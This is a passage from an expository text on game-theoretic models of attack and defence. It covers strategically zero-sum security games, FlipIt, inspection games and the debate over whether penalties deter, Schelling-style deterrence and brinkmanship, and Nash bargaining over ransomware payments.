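In their model, the attacker targets one facility or none, and the defender secures any number of facilities. The system has a usage cost $C$, such as the average cost of travel on a road network. The attacker wants this cost to be high and the defender wants it to be low. A successful attack changes it, while an attack on a secured facility has no effect. The attacker pays $p_A$ for an attack and the defender pays $p_D$ for each secured facility. If $n_A$ is the number of facilities attacked and $n_D$ the number secured, the payoffs are

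$$u_A=C-p_An_A,\qquad u_D=-C-p_Dn_D.$$

The usage cost cancels when we add the payoffs, leaving $-p_An_A-p_Dn_D$. The first term depends only on the attacker's action and the second only on the defender's, so the game passes Moulin and Vial's test with $u=v=1$. To make it zero-sum, Wu and Amin add the defender's spending to the attacker's payoff and the attacker's spending to the defender's.

The example is a network of three roads with a normal usage cost of 17. A successful attack raises the cost to 20, 19 or 18, depending on which road is attacked. Suppose an attack costs 1.5 and securing a road costs 0.6. The table shows the payoffs when the players consider only the first road.

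| Attacker | Defender | Original payoffs | Zero-sum payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not attack | Does not secure the road | (17, −17) | (17, −17) |
| Does not attack | Secures the road | (17, −17.6) | (17.6, −17.6) |
| Attacks | Does not secure the road | (18.5, −20) | (18.5, −18.5) |
| Attacks | Secures the road | (15.5, −17.6) | (16.1, −16.1) |

In both versions, securing the road improves the defender's payoff against an attack by 2.4, and attacking a secured road lowers the attacker's payoff by 1.5. But compared with no attack and no security spending, a failed attack on the secured road leaves both sides worse off under the original payoffs, while it leaves the defender better off under the zero-sum payoffs.

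In the game with all three roads, attacking the third is not worthwhile, because the attack costs 1.5 and would raise the usage cost by only 1. In equilibrium, the attacker targets the first road with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.3, and otherwise does nothing. The defender secures the first road with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.25. Securing the first road costs 0.6 and prevents an expected loss of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so the defender is indifferent between securing it and leaving it unsecured. The same calculation works for the second road. The attacker expects a payoff of 17 from attacking either of these roads or doing nothing.

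The equivalence depends on the players moving simultaneously. If the defender moves first and the attacker sees the probabilities, the defender can influence whether an attack takes place, and therefore the amount that depends on the attacker's action. In the example, the defender can announce the same probabilities as before, and in equilibrium the attacker now stays away, which raises the defender's payoff from −18.2 to −17.45.

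The zero-sum version has no such advantage. In that version, the defender receives 1.5 for every attack, which exactly offsets the expected damage from an attack on either of the first two roads, so the defender gains nothing by deterring the attacker. Wu and Amin point out that their sequential game is no longer strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game.

### Three targets that need three exchange rates

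In a security game, a defender spreads limited protection over targets and an attacker chooses which to attack. Protecting a target makes an attack on it better for the defender and worse for the attacker. With two targets and one guard, this property guarantees that some positive exchange rate satisfies the test. An example from Korzhyk and colleagues shows that the guarantee does not always hold with three targets.

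| | Defender covers 1 | Defender covers 2 | Defender covers 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacker chooses 1** | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| **Attacker chooses 2** | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, 0) |
| **Attacker chooses 3** | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 3) |

The attacker finds the targets equally attractive, but the defender gets 1, 2 or 3 for catching the attacker, depending on where it happens. If the game were strategically zero-sum, there would be positive numbers $u$ and $v$, amounts $r_1,r_2,r_3$ for the attacker's actions, and amounts $c_1,c_2,c_3$ for the defender's, such that

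$$\begin{pmatrix}v&u&u\\u&2v&u\\u&u&3v\end{pmatrix}
=\begin{pmatrix}r_1+c_1&r_1+c_2&r_1+c_3\\r_2+c_1&r_2+c_2&r_2+c_3\\r_3+c_1&r_3+c_2&r_3+c_3\end{pmatrix}.$$

In the first row, $r_1+c_2$ and $r_1+c_3$ both equal $u$, so $c_2=c_3$. The second row gives $c_1=c_3$, so all three column amounts are equal. Comparing entries within columns shows that the row amounts are equal too. Every cell on the right must therefore contain the same number, so $v=2v=3v$, which is impossible because $v$ is positive.

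We can also see the problem by looking at two targets at a time. Targets 1 and 2 by themselves need an exchange rate of $u/v=3/2$, targets 1 and 3 need 2, and targets 2 and 3 need 5/2, so no single rate works for all three targets. Korzhyk and colleagues can still use a zero-sum game to solve this one, but they have to convert the attacker's probabilities as well as the payoffs.

### A change of target that helps both players

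Unilaterally competitive games also generalise zero-sum games. In these games, a change of strategy by one player raises or maintains that player's payoff exactly when it lowers or maintains the other's. Heyman and Gupta trace the definition to Kats and Thisse, who introduced it in 1992 along with a weaker version. The weaker version requires only that a player's strict gain must not raise the opponent's payoff, and that a change that leaves the player's own payoff the same must leave the opponent's the same. In two-player games of either kind, equilibria are interchangeable and give the same payoffs.

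Security games can violate even the weaker version. An attacker may leave a sensitive, well-defended target for an easier one that matters less to the defender. Korzhyk and colleagues give this example:

| | Defender covers 1 | Defender covers 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker chooses 1** | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| **Attacker chooses 2** | (3, 2) | (2, 3) |

If the defender covers target 1, an attacker who switches from target 1 to target 2 changes the payoffs from (0, 1) to (3, 2). If the defender covers target 2, the same switch changes them from (1, 0) to (2, 3). Both players gain in either case, so the game is not unilaterally competitive.

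It is nevertheless strategically zero-sum. The payoffs add up to 1 when the attacker chooses target 1 and to 5 when the attacker chooses target 2, whatever the defender covers. Subtracting these sums from the defender's payoffs gives an equivalent zero-sum game:

| | Defender covers 1 | Defender covers 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker chooses 1** | (0, 0) | (1, −1) |
| **Attacker chooses 2** | (3, −3) | (2, −2) |

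In both versions, the only equilibrium has the attacker choosing target 2 and the defender covering it. But when the defender covers target 1, an attacker who switches to target 2 raises the defender's payoff by 1 in the original game and lowers it by 3 in the zero-sum version.

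## Mutual damage from costly attack, defence and inspection

In the equilibrium of Wu and Amin's road network, the attacker's average payoff is 17, the same as if it had stayed away, while the defender's is −18.2 instead of −17. Their combined payoff is therefore 1.2 lower than it would have been without the contest, which equals the average total the two sides spend on attacking and securing roads. Even so, neither could do better by changing strategy alone.

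### A contest that uses up the whole prize

*FlipIt* (2013), by van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, shows how large this waste can become. In its game, an attacker and a defender compete for a resource such as a password, a cryptographic key or a computer. Either player can take control at any moment by paying for a move. The attacker might trick an employee into opening an infected file, and the defender might reinstall the software. Neither player sees the other's moves, so a player may pay to retake something it already controls.

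A player's benefit is the share of time it spends in control minus the average cost of its moves. Suppose the attacker moves $a$ times a day and the defender $d$ times a day, and their moves cost $k_A$ and $k_D$. We measure these costs in days of control. If the attacker is in control for a share $s$ of the time, the payoffs are

$$u_A=s-k_Aa,\qquad u_D=1-s-k_Dd.$$

Suppose each player moves at regular intervals, with a random starting time so that the opponent can't plan to move just afterwards. If the defender moves at least as often as the attacker, the chance that the attacker moves between two consecutive defender moves is $a/d$. Such a move comes halfway through the interval on average, so the attacker controls the resource for an average of half the interval. The attacker's share of the time is therefore $s=a/(2d)$. If the attacker moves at least as often as the defender, the same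 reasoning gives the defender a share of $d/(2a)$, so $s=1-d/(2a)$.

Now let both players pay the same cost $k$ per move, and suppose the defender moves at the rate $d=1/(2k)$. An attacker who moves no faster than this gets

$$u_A=\frac{a}{2d}-ka=ka-ka=0.$$

A faster attacker gets $1-d/(2a)-ka$, which is 0 when $a=d$ and falls as $a$ increases. The attacker therefore can't do better than 0, and $a=1/(2k)$ is one of its best replies. The same is true for the defender, so both moving at the rate $1/(2k)$ is a Nash equilibrium. Van Dijk and colleagues obtain the same rates by finding where the two players' best-reply curves cross.

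In this equilibrium, each player controls the resource half the time and spends $k\times 1/(2k)=1/2$ on moves, so each has a net payoff of zero. Together they spend the entire value of the resource, which economists call rent dissipation. If a move costs as much as a day of control is worth, each player moves every two days. Halving the cost for both players wouldn't help, because they would then move every day and spend just as much.

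Whether this counts as mutual damage depends on the reference outcome. The defender controls the resource at the start, so if neither player moves, the attacker's payoff is 0 and the defender's is 1. Compared with that outcome, the defender loses its entire payoff in equilibrium and the attacker loses nothing. But both are worse off than if they each moved half as often, since each would still control the resource half the time and would keep a payoff of 1/4.

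The truce is hard to maintain. If the defender keeps to the slower rate, the attacker does best by speeding up to about $0.35/k$, which raises the attacker's payoff to 0.29 and cuts the defender's to 0.10. Van Dijk and colleagues suggest that cooperative strategies such as tit for tat may matter when players learn about each other's past moves, but leave the analysis of that game open.

FlipIt, like Wu and Amin's game, is strategically zero-sum because each player's spending depends only on its own choice. But the payoffs in the equivalent constant-sum game always add up to 1, so they don't show how much the players waste.

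### When one side can move more cheaply

If the players' move costs differ, the player with the lower cost keeps part of the prize. Van Dijk and colleagues illustrate their theorem with a move cost of 1 for the defender and 1.5 for the attacker, which gives the following equilibrium.

| | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| **Cost per move** | 1.5 | 1 |
| **Moves per day** | 2/9 | 1/3 |
| **Share of time in control** | 1/3 | 2/3 |
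| **Spending per day** | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **Benefit** | 0 | 1/3 |

In general, when the defender's moves are cheaper, the equilibrium rates are

$$d=\frac{1}{2k_A},\qquad a=\frac{k_D}{2k_A^2},$$

and the payoffs are $(0,\,1-k_D/k_A)$. If the attacker's moves are cheaper, the roles are reversed. The two players together spend a share of the prize equal to the lower cost divided by the higher one. A defender whose moves cost a tenth as much as the attacker's therefore keeps nine tenths of the value.

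The defender's rate in this formula depends only on the attacker's cost. At that rate, the attacker neither gains nor loses by moving. If the defender's cost per move falls further, the defender keeps moving at the same rate, but the attacker moves less often.

*Flip the Cloud* (2015) extends the calculation to players who value control differently. The equilibrium rates then depend on each player's cost relative to the value it places on control. If the attacker values control half as much as the defender does, the equilibrium rates are the same as if its moves cost twice as much.

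A defender can also move so often that the attacker gives up. If the defender moves at a rate above $1/(2k_A)$, the intervals between its moves are shorter than $2k_A$. An attacker who moves once in such an interval controls, on average, at most half of it, which is worth less than the move's cost, $k_A$. This is why van Dijk and colleagues recommend systems that are cheap to reset, such as virtual machines that a company can rebuild from a clean copy. The strategy can work if the defender commits to its rate in advance. It is not an equilibrium when both players choose their rates at the same time, because once the attacker has given up, the defender would rather save money by moving less.

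These results depend on what the players can observe. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that moving at regular intervals is better than moving at independent random intervals at the same average rate, provided neither player learns anything during the game. But an attacker who has stolen a password can check whether it still works by trying to log in. If the owner resets it every Monday at nine, the attacker can steal it again five minutes later and keep it for nearly a week.

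Against an attacker who learns when the last reset happened, the defender can draw the intervals between resets from an exponential distribution, so that knowing the time since the last reset does not help predict the next. To drive this attacker out, the defender needs to reset at an average rate of $1/k_A$, twice the rate that is enough against an attacker who learns nothing. If the two players' moves cost the same, the defender again spends the whole value of the resource on resets.

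### Inspections and violations

A FlipIt player can always stop moving, so neither player can average less than zero in equilibrium. Similarly, an attacker who can stay away and be sure of getting its reference payoff cannot do worse on average in equilibrium than it would by not attacking. Some outcomes of equilibrium play can still damage both sides, as inspection games show.

*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces these models to the arms control and disarmament problems of the 1960s. Researchers later applied them to accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance. Like von Stengel, Avenhaus (2004) ranks deterrence above detection in the inspector's priorities in *Applications of Inspection Games*.

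Suppose a factory can save 5 by secretly dumping waste, but loses 5 overall if an inspector catches it. An inspection costs the inspector 1. Dumping does 10 in damage if nobody detects it and 3 if the inspector finds it in time. The payoffs, with the factory's first, are

| | Inspector inspects | Inspector does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Factory violates** | (−5, −4) | (5, −10) |
| **Factory complies** | (0, −1) | (0, 0) |

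Both players prefer compliance without an inspection to a detected violation, but no cell is an equilibrium. If the factory complies, the inspector would rather save the cost of inspecting. The factory would then violate, the inspector would start inspecting, and the factory would go back to complying.

In the mixed equilibrium, each player's probabilities make the other indifferent between its two actions. Let $p$ be the probability of an inspection. The factory expects $5(1-p)-5p=5-10p$ from violating and 0 from complying, so $p=1/2$. Let $q$ be the probability of a violation. The inspector expects $-4q-(1-q)=-1-3q$ from inspecting and $-10q$ from not inspecting. These are equal when $q=1/7$.

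The expected payoffs are 0 for the factory and −10/7 for the inspector, so the factory is no better off than if it always complied. The inspector's average loss of 10/7 is made up of 1/2 from inspections and 13/14 from dumping damage. With probability 1/14, the factory violates and the inspector catches it, which leaves both worse off than if the factory had complied and the inspector had not inspected. The factory accepts some risk of this outcome because it might escape detection, and the inspector accepts it because they would lose just as much on average by not inspecting.

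This game also passes Moulin and Vial's test, with $u=7$ and $v=10$, so an equivalent zero-sum game would give the right probabilities for inspection and violation but the wrong payoffs.

### Why a heavier penalty can leave violations unchanged

Suppose the government raises the factory's loss on detection from 5 to 10. The factory now expects $5(1-p)-10p=5-15p$ from violating, so the equilibrium probability of inspection falls to 1/3. The inspector's payoffs have not changed, so the same probability of violation still makes the inspector indifferent.

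| | Loss of 5 if caught | Loss of 10 if caught |
|---|---|---|
| **Probability of inspection** | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| **Probability of violation** | 1/7 | 1/7 |
| **Detected violation** | 1/14 | 1/21 |
| **Undetected violation** | 1/14 | 2/21 |
| **Expected payoffs** | (0, −10/7) | (0, −10/7) |

The heavier penalty therefore leads to fewer inspections and more undetected dumping. The inspector saves 1/6 on inspections but suffers 1/6 more damage, so its expected payoff stays the same. Reducing the cost of inspections would help more. If an inspection cost 1/2 instead of 1, the probability of a violation would fall to 1/14 and the inspector's average loss would halve.

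The political scientist George Tsebelis used this result to criticise standard thinking about crime. As Spengler recounts, Gary Becker had argued in 1968 that crime depends on the size of the penalty and the probability of detection, and that a maximum penalty with minimal detection effort deters crime best. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, objected that this treats the police like the weather. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can treat the chance of rain as given, but someone deciding whether to speed faces police officers who are also making a decision. Tsebelis called confusing these two situations the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. Tsebelis (1990) concluded that under a wide variety of conditions a more severe penalty has no effect on criminal behaviour at equilibrium.

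Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992) replied in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?* that the conditions are narrower than this suggests. They showed that the result fails if the policy-maker moves first, for example by announcing an inspection rate. Even when the players move simultaneously, it holds only if they choose among separate options and the change in payoffs is small enough. For example, if the fine were so low that the factory still came out 1 ahead when caught, it would always violate. Raising the fine until the factory lost 5 when caught would then reduce the probability of violation from 1 to 1/7, but further increases would have no effect.

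Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, questioned the payoffs. He broke them into their parts, rebuilt the game using empirical findings, and found that the severity of punishment may affect offending after all.

The result can also change when the inspector has a limited number of visits. Melvin Dresher studied this problem, and von Stengel extends Dresher's game to payoffs that are not zero-sum. In a small case, the inspector has one inspection over two days, and the other party plans at most one violation and can see whether the inspector has come. If a violation goes undetected, the violator gains 1 and the inspector loses 1. If it is detected, the violator loses $b$ and the inspector, in this example, loses 1/2.

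| | Inspects on day 1 | Saves the inspection for day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Violates on day 1** | (−b, −1/2) | (1, −1) |
| **Waits until day 2** | (1, −1): violates safely | (0, 0): complies |

In equilibrium, the inspector inspects on day 1 with probability $1/(2+b)$, and the violator acts on day 1 with probability 2/3, whatever the penalty. Suppose the penalty $b$ rises from 1 to 2. The inspector then inspects less often on day 1, so the violator less often gets a safe second day. The total probability of a violation falls from 7/9 to 3/4, but the probability of a *successful* violation rises from 5/9 to 7/12. The heavier penalty hurts the violator, whose expected payoff falls from 1/3 to 1/4, but doesn't help the inspector, whose expected payoff stays at −2/3.

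### Penalties outside equilibrium

These calculations all assume that both sides have found the equilibrium. The inspector has to anticipate that a heavier penalty will make people more careful, and so inspect less often. Potential offenders have to anticipate that drop in inspections. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, uses the term "strategic incentive effect" for the way a player's incentives change only the other player's behaviour when each side tries to outsmart the other.

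Real people may not reason that far. Rauhut and Junker (2009) tested the theory in two laboratory experiments and put their conclusion in the title, *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*. If potential offenders respond to the penalty without working out how inspectors will respond, a heavier penalty can deter them. However, Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, notes that many field studies have failed to find that higher punishment reduces crime. The equilibrium result is one possible explanation, though the studies alone don't show that inspectors had reduced their inspections.

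In *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) drop the assumption that players reason strategically. Instead, citizens copy more successful citizens and inspectors copy more successful inspectors. In very large populations, crime and inspection rise and fall in cycles. When crime is common, more inspectors find it worthwhile to inspect, so crime falls, and then inspection falls too. The average crime rate over a full cycle is exactly the equilibrium rate, so the penalty still has no effect on it. But a heavy penalty makes the swings larger, and at the peak nearly every citizen may be committing crimes.

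In a small population, chance eventually eliminates all but one type of behaviour in each group. Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors, with half the citizens initially committing crimes and half the inspectors inspecting, and ran the simulation 100,000 times for each setting. With the gain from crime held fixed, crime almost always died out when the penalty was either very heavy or barely larger than the gain. Crime was most likely to take over at penalties in between.

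The shape of the cycles explains this. With a very heavy penalty, the crime rate comes close to zero at its lowest point, so a small random fluctuation can eliminate the last criminals. With a light penalty, the share of inspectors who inspect comes close to 100%. Once they all inspect, there is no one left to imitate who doesn't inspect, so crime is never worthwhile again.

The result is therefore sensitive to the rule that people only copy each other. Once crime has disappeared from the simulation it cannot return, whereas a real citizen can think of breaking the law without seeing a neighbour do it. When inspectors are extremely rare compared with citizens, the penalty also loses its influence, and the outcome depends on whether crime starts above or below the level at which inspecting is worthwhile. If it starts below that level, inspectors stop inspecting and everyone ends up a criminal.

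Ishikawa and Fontanari's inspectors also have different motives from the factory's inspector. Their reward for each offender they catch is larger than the cost of inspecting, so a detected crime leaves them better off than if there had been no crime. Undetected crime costs them nothing. The model can show how penalties affect the amount of crime, but a detected violation in it damages only the offender.

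## Threats that would hurt both sides if carried out

Inspectors catch some violators even in equilibrium, so mutual damage does occur in inspection games. In deterrence by retaliation, the defender threatens to answer an attack with something disastrous for both sides, and if the threat works, the attacker holds back and the damage never occurs. The same idea underlies doomsday equilibria, in which any deviation that spoils one player's goal spoils everyone's.

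In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Schelling (1960) defines a threat as a player's assertion that, if the other player misbehaves, they will do something they would then prefer not to do. A householder who promises to shoot a trespasser is making a threat, because the householder would rather not shoot. Promising to call the police is what Schelling calls a warning, since the householder would want to call them anyway.

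### Why deterrence needs a non-zero-sum game

Suppose retaliation would lower an attacker's payoff from 1 to −9. In a zero-sum game, it would raise the defender's payoff from −1 to 9, so the defender would want to retaliate and would not need to threaten it. An action that hurt the defender would benefit the attacker by the same amount, so the attacker would not fear it. Threats in Schelling's sense require an action that hurts both players, so they cannot deter anyone in a zero-sum game.

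Schelling also points out that the two kinds of game call for opposite approaches to secrecy. The guard in the game with two servers must hide from the attacker which server is unprotected, while a defender who threatens retaliation wants the attacker to know exactly what will happen.

### The deterrence game

In a simple deterrence game, the attacker first decides whether to attack. The defender sees an attack and then either concedes or retaliates.

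| Attacker | Defender | Payoffs (attacker, defender) |
|---|---|---|
| Does not attack | No decision to make | (0, 0) |
| Attacks | Concedes | (1, −1) |
| Attacks | Retaliates | (−9, −9) |

We solve the game backwards. After an attack, the defender gets −1 from conceding and −9 from retaliating, so it concedes. The attacker expects this and attacks. The threat fails to deter the attack even though retaliation would harm the attacker nine times as much as a concession would benefit it.

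In another Nash equilibrium, the defender plans to retaliate and the attacker stays away. Quackenbush (2010) explains in *Deterrence theory* that this equilibrium is not subgame-perfect. The threat is empty, like the price war that Bonanno's monopolist plans, or a company's vow never to pay a ransom when refusing would cost it more than paying.

The game also fails Moulin and Vial's test, so no zero-sum game has the same incentives. The defender's plan affects payoffs only if there is an attack, in which case retaliating instead of conceding lowers the attacker's payoff by 10 and the defender's by 8. Because both payoffs fall, no positive rescaling can make the changes cancel out.

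The outcome depends on whether the defender prefers conceding or retaliating. If retaliation left the defender with −0.5 instead of −9, the defender would retaliate if attacked, so the attacker would stay away.

### Commitment, reputation and doubt

A defender can make its threat credible by making concession worse for itself. Schelling treats a commitment as a visible and irreversible reduction in some of one's own payoffs. Here the penalty for conceding must exceed 8. A penalty of 5 would leave the defender worse off, because it would still concede and would also suffer the penalty. Schelling's examples of commitments include staking national prestige on the response, giving the power to punish to someone who enjoys punishing, and stationing troops where any attack will involve them, as the United States did in Europe.

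It is hard to find a penalty for not retaliating that is large enough and that the defender cannot escape. A government that could avoid a nuclear war by breaking its word would have good reason to break it. Zagare and Kilgour (2009), in *Credibility and deterrence*, object that a theory that treats states as rational cannot also assume that they can commit themselves to irrational actions. The objection applies to theorists who assume the commitment without explaining what enforces it, but not when the penalty is real, because a real penalty makes retaliation the better choice. If the attacker fails to notice even a real commitment, both sides suffer the disaster.

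Reputation may also give the defender a reason to retaliate. Suppose the defender faces a series of attackers, and a single concession would encourage all the later ones to attack. Retaliating now leaves the defender 8 worse off than conceding, but 1 better off in each later encounter. If each encounter has a probability $q$ of leading to another, the expected number of later encounters is $q/(1-q)$. Retaliation is worthwhile when this number is greater than 8, which requires $q > 8/9$.

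This argument fails if everyone knows which encounter will be the last. The defender will concede in that one, because it has no further use for a reputation. It then has no reason to protect its reputation in the encounter before, so it will concede there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier encounter. Reinhard Selten called this the chain-store paradox. Reputation is also a poor reason to start a nuclear war, since a defender that may not survive the war cannot count on later encounters.

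A third possibility is that the attacker doesn't know the defender's preferences. Suppose the attacker believes there is a probability $p$ that the defender would rather retaliate than concede. The attacker's average payoff from attacking is then $(1-p)-9p=1-10p$, so the attacker doesn't attack if $p$ is greater than 1/10.

The defender has to maintain that doubt, which may be hard. Schelling warns that a defender who says only that it *may* retaliate invites the attacker to guess what the defender would prefer when it has to decide. If the attacker guesses that the defender will concede, and is right, later attackers will have less doubt.

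### Leaving the disaster to chance

Schelling's best-known solution relies on a risk that neither side fully controls. If one of two people in a rowing boat threatens to drown them both unless the other rows, the other is unlikely to believe the threat. Rocking the boat is more persuasive, because it might tip over even if nobody wants it to.

Let $g$ be the attacker's gain from an unpunished attack, $L$ its loss in a shared disaster and $r$ the probability that an attack leads to the disaster. The attacker gets 0 by staying away and an average of

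$$(1-r)g-rL$$

by attacking. This average is negative, and the threat deters the attacker, when

$$r>\frac{g}{g+L}.$$

With $g=1$ and $L=9$, the risk must be greater than 0.1. The defender needs less risk when the disaster is worse, so if $L$ were 999, any risk above 0.001 would be enough.

Schelling argues that American forces in Europe could help deter a Soviet attack even if they had little hope of winning, because even a limited war would raise the risk of a general war that neither side wanted. He calls deliberately creating such a risk brinkmanship. He compares the brink to a slope that gets steeper and more slippery, so a player who steps onto it may fall without deciding to jump.

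A defender who wants to reverse an attack, not just prevent one, may need to maintain the risk until the attacker withdraws. At 1 per cent a week, the cumulative risk passes 10 per cent in the eleventh week. An attacker with the payoffs above would therefore do better to withdraw at once than to hold out for eleven weeks, even if the defender would then give in.

### How much risk is too much

If a threat is certain to work, it doesn't matter how terrible it is, because nobody will have to carry it out. But threats can fail. The attacker may not hear the threat, or may care less about the disaster than the defender thinks. Let $P$ be the probability that the attacker attacks anyway, $c$ the defender's loss from conceding and $D$ its larger loss in the disaster. If the defender makes no threat, the attacker attacks and the defender loses $c$. If it makes the threat, its average loss is

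$$P[(1-r)c+rD].$$

The threat is worth making only if this is less than $c$, which gives Schelling's upper limit on the risk:

$$r<\frac{(1-P)c}{P(D-c)}.$$

With $c=1$, $D=9$ and a one-in-five chance of failure, the limit is 0.5, so the defender should choose a risk between 0.1 and 0.5, preferably close to 0.1.

| Defender's policy | Defender's average loss |
|---|---|
| Concede without making a threat | 1 |
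| Threaten a risk just above 0.1 | About 0.36 |
| Threaten a risk of 0.5 | 1 |
| Threaten certain retaliation | 1.8 |

If the probability that the threat fails is greater than 5/9, the upper limit falls below 0.1. Any risk large enough to deter the attacker is then too large for the defender to accept.

The disaster may also happen before the attacker has time to comply. In one of Schelling's examples, a driver speeds up to make an armed hitchhiker throw a gun out of the window. The speed frightens the hitchhiker only because it endangers them both, and the danger lasts until the gun is gone. Suppose such an early disaster has probability $ar$ and the attacker otherwise complies. The defender should then run the risk only if the expected loss $arD$ is less than $c$, which means $r<c/(aD)$. With $a=1/2$ and the same losses as before, this limit is 2/9.

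A threat that leaves disaster to chance can still lack credibility. After an attack that nothing can reverse, a defender who would rather concede than face disaster would also rather concede than run a small risk of it. For the threat to be credible, either the defender must be unable to stop the risk, or the risk must have some chance of making the attacker withdraw. According to Quackenbush, Robert Powell has shown that threats of this kind can deter in a perfect equilibrium, where the defender rationally chooses to raise the risk.

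Quackenbush argues on historical grounds that threats based on chance do not seem credible. These threats require that a war can start by accident, and the usual example is the First World War. But Marc Trachtenberg examined the crisis of July 1914 and found little evidence that events had moved out of control. Quackenbush's conclusion is too strong, because Trachtenberg's work removes a famous example of an accidental war but doesn't show that the risk is zero. Even a very small risk can deter when the potential loss is enormous.

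### Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma

In the deterrence game, only the attacker can start a conflict. If both sides can, theorists often use the game of Chicken, named after a contest in which two drivers head towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Each would rather yield than crash, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side would rather fight than be the only one to yield. The table ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

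| Outcome | Chicken | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both yield | (3, 3) | (3, 3) |
| Only the attacker yields | (2, 4) | (1, 4) |
| Only the defender yields | (4, 2) | (4, 1) |
| Neither yields | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |

If the players choose simultaneously, Chicken has two equilibria without randomisation. In each, one player yields and the other stands firm. Zagare notes in *Perfect Deterrence Theory* that peace is not an equilibrium, because either player could gain by standing firm while the other yielded. Conflict isn't one either, so theorists who model nuclear rivalry as Chicken blame war on miscalculation.

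Players who randomise can still collide without miscalculating. Suppose each player gets 0 if both yield and −9 if neither does and they collide. If only one yields, that player gets −1 and the other gets 1. In the mixed equilibrium, each stands firm with probability 1/9, so they collide with probability 1/81. Each player's average payoff is −1/9, which is worse than if both had yielded.

A simultaneous prisoner's dilemma has the same incentives as Alice and Bob's exchange of information, so conflict is the only equilibrium. But deterrence works with the same preferences if the attacker moves first and the defender then responds. The defender would rather fight than yield to an attack, so its threat is credible, and the attacker doesn't attack because it prefers peace to conflict. If the players have Chicken preferences instead, the defender would rather yield than fight, so the attacker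 will attack.

Fred Lawson objected that applications of game theory to international conflict generally find more reliable cooperation in Chicken than in the prisoner's dilemma. In *Deterrence Theory, Then and Now*, Zagare (2013) replied that Lawson had confused simultaneous games with sequential ones. The two kinds can have different outcomes even if the players' preferences are the same.

### The dispute over classical deterrence theory

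Zagare and Kilgour argue that classical deterrence theory, the tradition that includes Schelling, is inconsistent. If war is the worst outcome for everyone, a state that carries out its threat acts against its own interests. Theorists therefore have to assume that states are rational when a threat deters them and irrational when they threaten mutual destruction.

Perfect deterrence theory, an alternative to classical deterrence theory, allows some states to prefer fighting to conceding. In this theory, a threat is credible if carrying it out would be rational, and capable if carrying it out would leave the attacker worse off than the status quo. When the players know each other's preferences, the theory accepts only subgame-perfect equilibria.

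Zagare uses a longer game to show that a credible threat is neither necessary nor sufficient for deterrence. The attacker may make a demand, which the defender can concede or resist. If the defender resists, the attacker can back down or fight. Each column gives a different set of preferences, again ranked from 4 to 1.

| Outcome | Attacker prefers conflict to the status quo | Attacker would back down | Attacker would fight |
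|---|---|---|---|
| No demand (status quo) | (2, 4) | (3, 4) | (3, 4) |
| Defender concedes | (4, 1) | (4, 2) | (4, 2) |
| Attacker backs down | (1, 3) | (2, 3) | (1, 3) |
| Conflict | (3, 2) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| **Result** | **Conflict** | **No demand** | **Defender concedes** |

An attacker who prefers conflict to the status quo makes its demand even though the defender will resist. If conflict is the worst outcome for both, the defender's threat to fight is not credible, but the defender can safely resist because it knows the attacker will back down. The attacker therefore makes no demand. If only the attacker's ranking changes, so that it would rather fight than back down, the defender concedes and deterrence fails.

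Some critics see less of a break with the older theory. Stephen Walt argued that Zagare and Kilgour had reinvented its central elements, and Patrick Morgan maintains that there are several deterrence strategies but only one deterrence theory. Powell's work challenges the charge of inconsistency more directly, because it keeps the classical assumption that war is the worst outcome but requires rational choices throughout. The charge is therefore strongest against threats of certain retaliation that nothing enforces.

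Zagare (2023) adds that people can draw almost any conclusion from an inconsistent theory, so he is not surprised that classical theorists with the same assumptions disagree about whether Iran should have nuclear weapons. Yet policy disagreements alone are weak evidence of inconsistency. In his reply to Lawson, Zagare acknowledged that he and Quackenbush had taken somewhat different positions on missile defence, though both use perfect deterrence theory. He compared such disagreements to two economists using the same model but expecting different growth rates.

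## Mutual profit through ransoms, bounties and purchases

When deterrence fails, the two sides may still have something to bargain over. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money for the key. The attacker usually has little use for the files, while the victim may need them badly, so both can prefer a payment to a refusal.

### Dividing the gain from a deal

The disagreement outcome is what happens if negotiations fail. Suppose the payoffs are (0, −100) if a company refuses to pay, with the attacker's payoff first, and returning the company's data would cost the attacker 2. These payoffs leave out the cost of the attack, which the attacker can't recover either way.

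If the company pays a ransom $x$ and gets its data back, the payoffs are $(x-2,\,-x)$. Both sides prefer this outcome to a refusal if $x$ is between 2 and 100. The payoffs sum to −2 whatever the ransom, compared with −100 after a refusal, so a deal creates a surplus of 98 for the two sides to divide.

John Nash proposed a way to divide it in 1950. If $d_A$ and $d_D$ are the attacker's and defender's payoffs from disagreement, the Nash bargaining solution is the agreement that maximises the product of their gains,

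$$(u_A-d_A)(u_D-d_D).$$

Here the product is $(x-2)(100-x)$. The two factors always add up to 98, so their product is largest when both are 49. The ransom is therefore 51, and the result is (49, −51).

Nash proved that only this solution satisfies four conditions. It leaves no possible gains unused, gives players in identical positions the same payoff, stays the same when we remove options the players would not have chosen, and does not depend on how we scale or shift each player's payoffs. The solution therefore needs no exchange rate between the players' payoffs, unlike the split into common and opposed interests. If we multiply the company's payoffs by 3, every product triples, and a ransom of 51 still gives the largest. But the two sides split the money equally only if both are neutral about risk. If a loss of 100 might bankrupt the company, it would pay more than 51, because it has more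 to fear from a breakdown in the talks.

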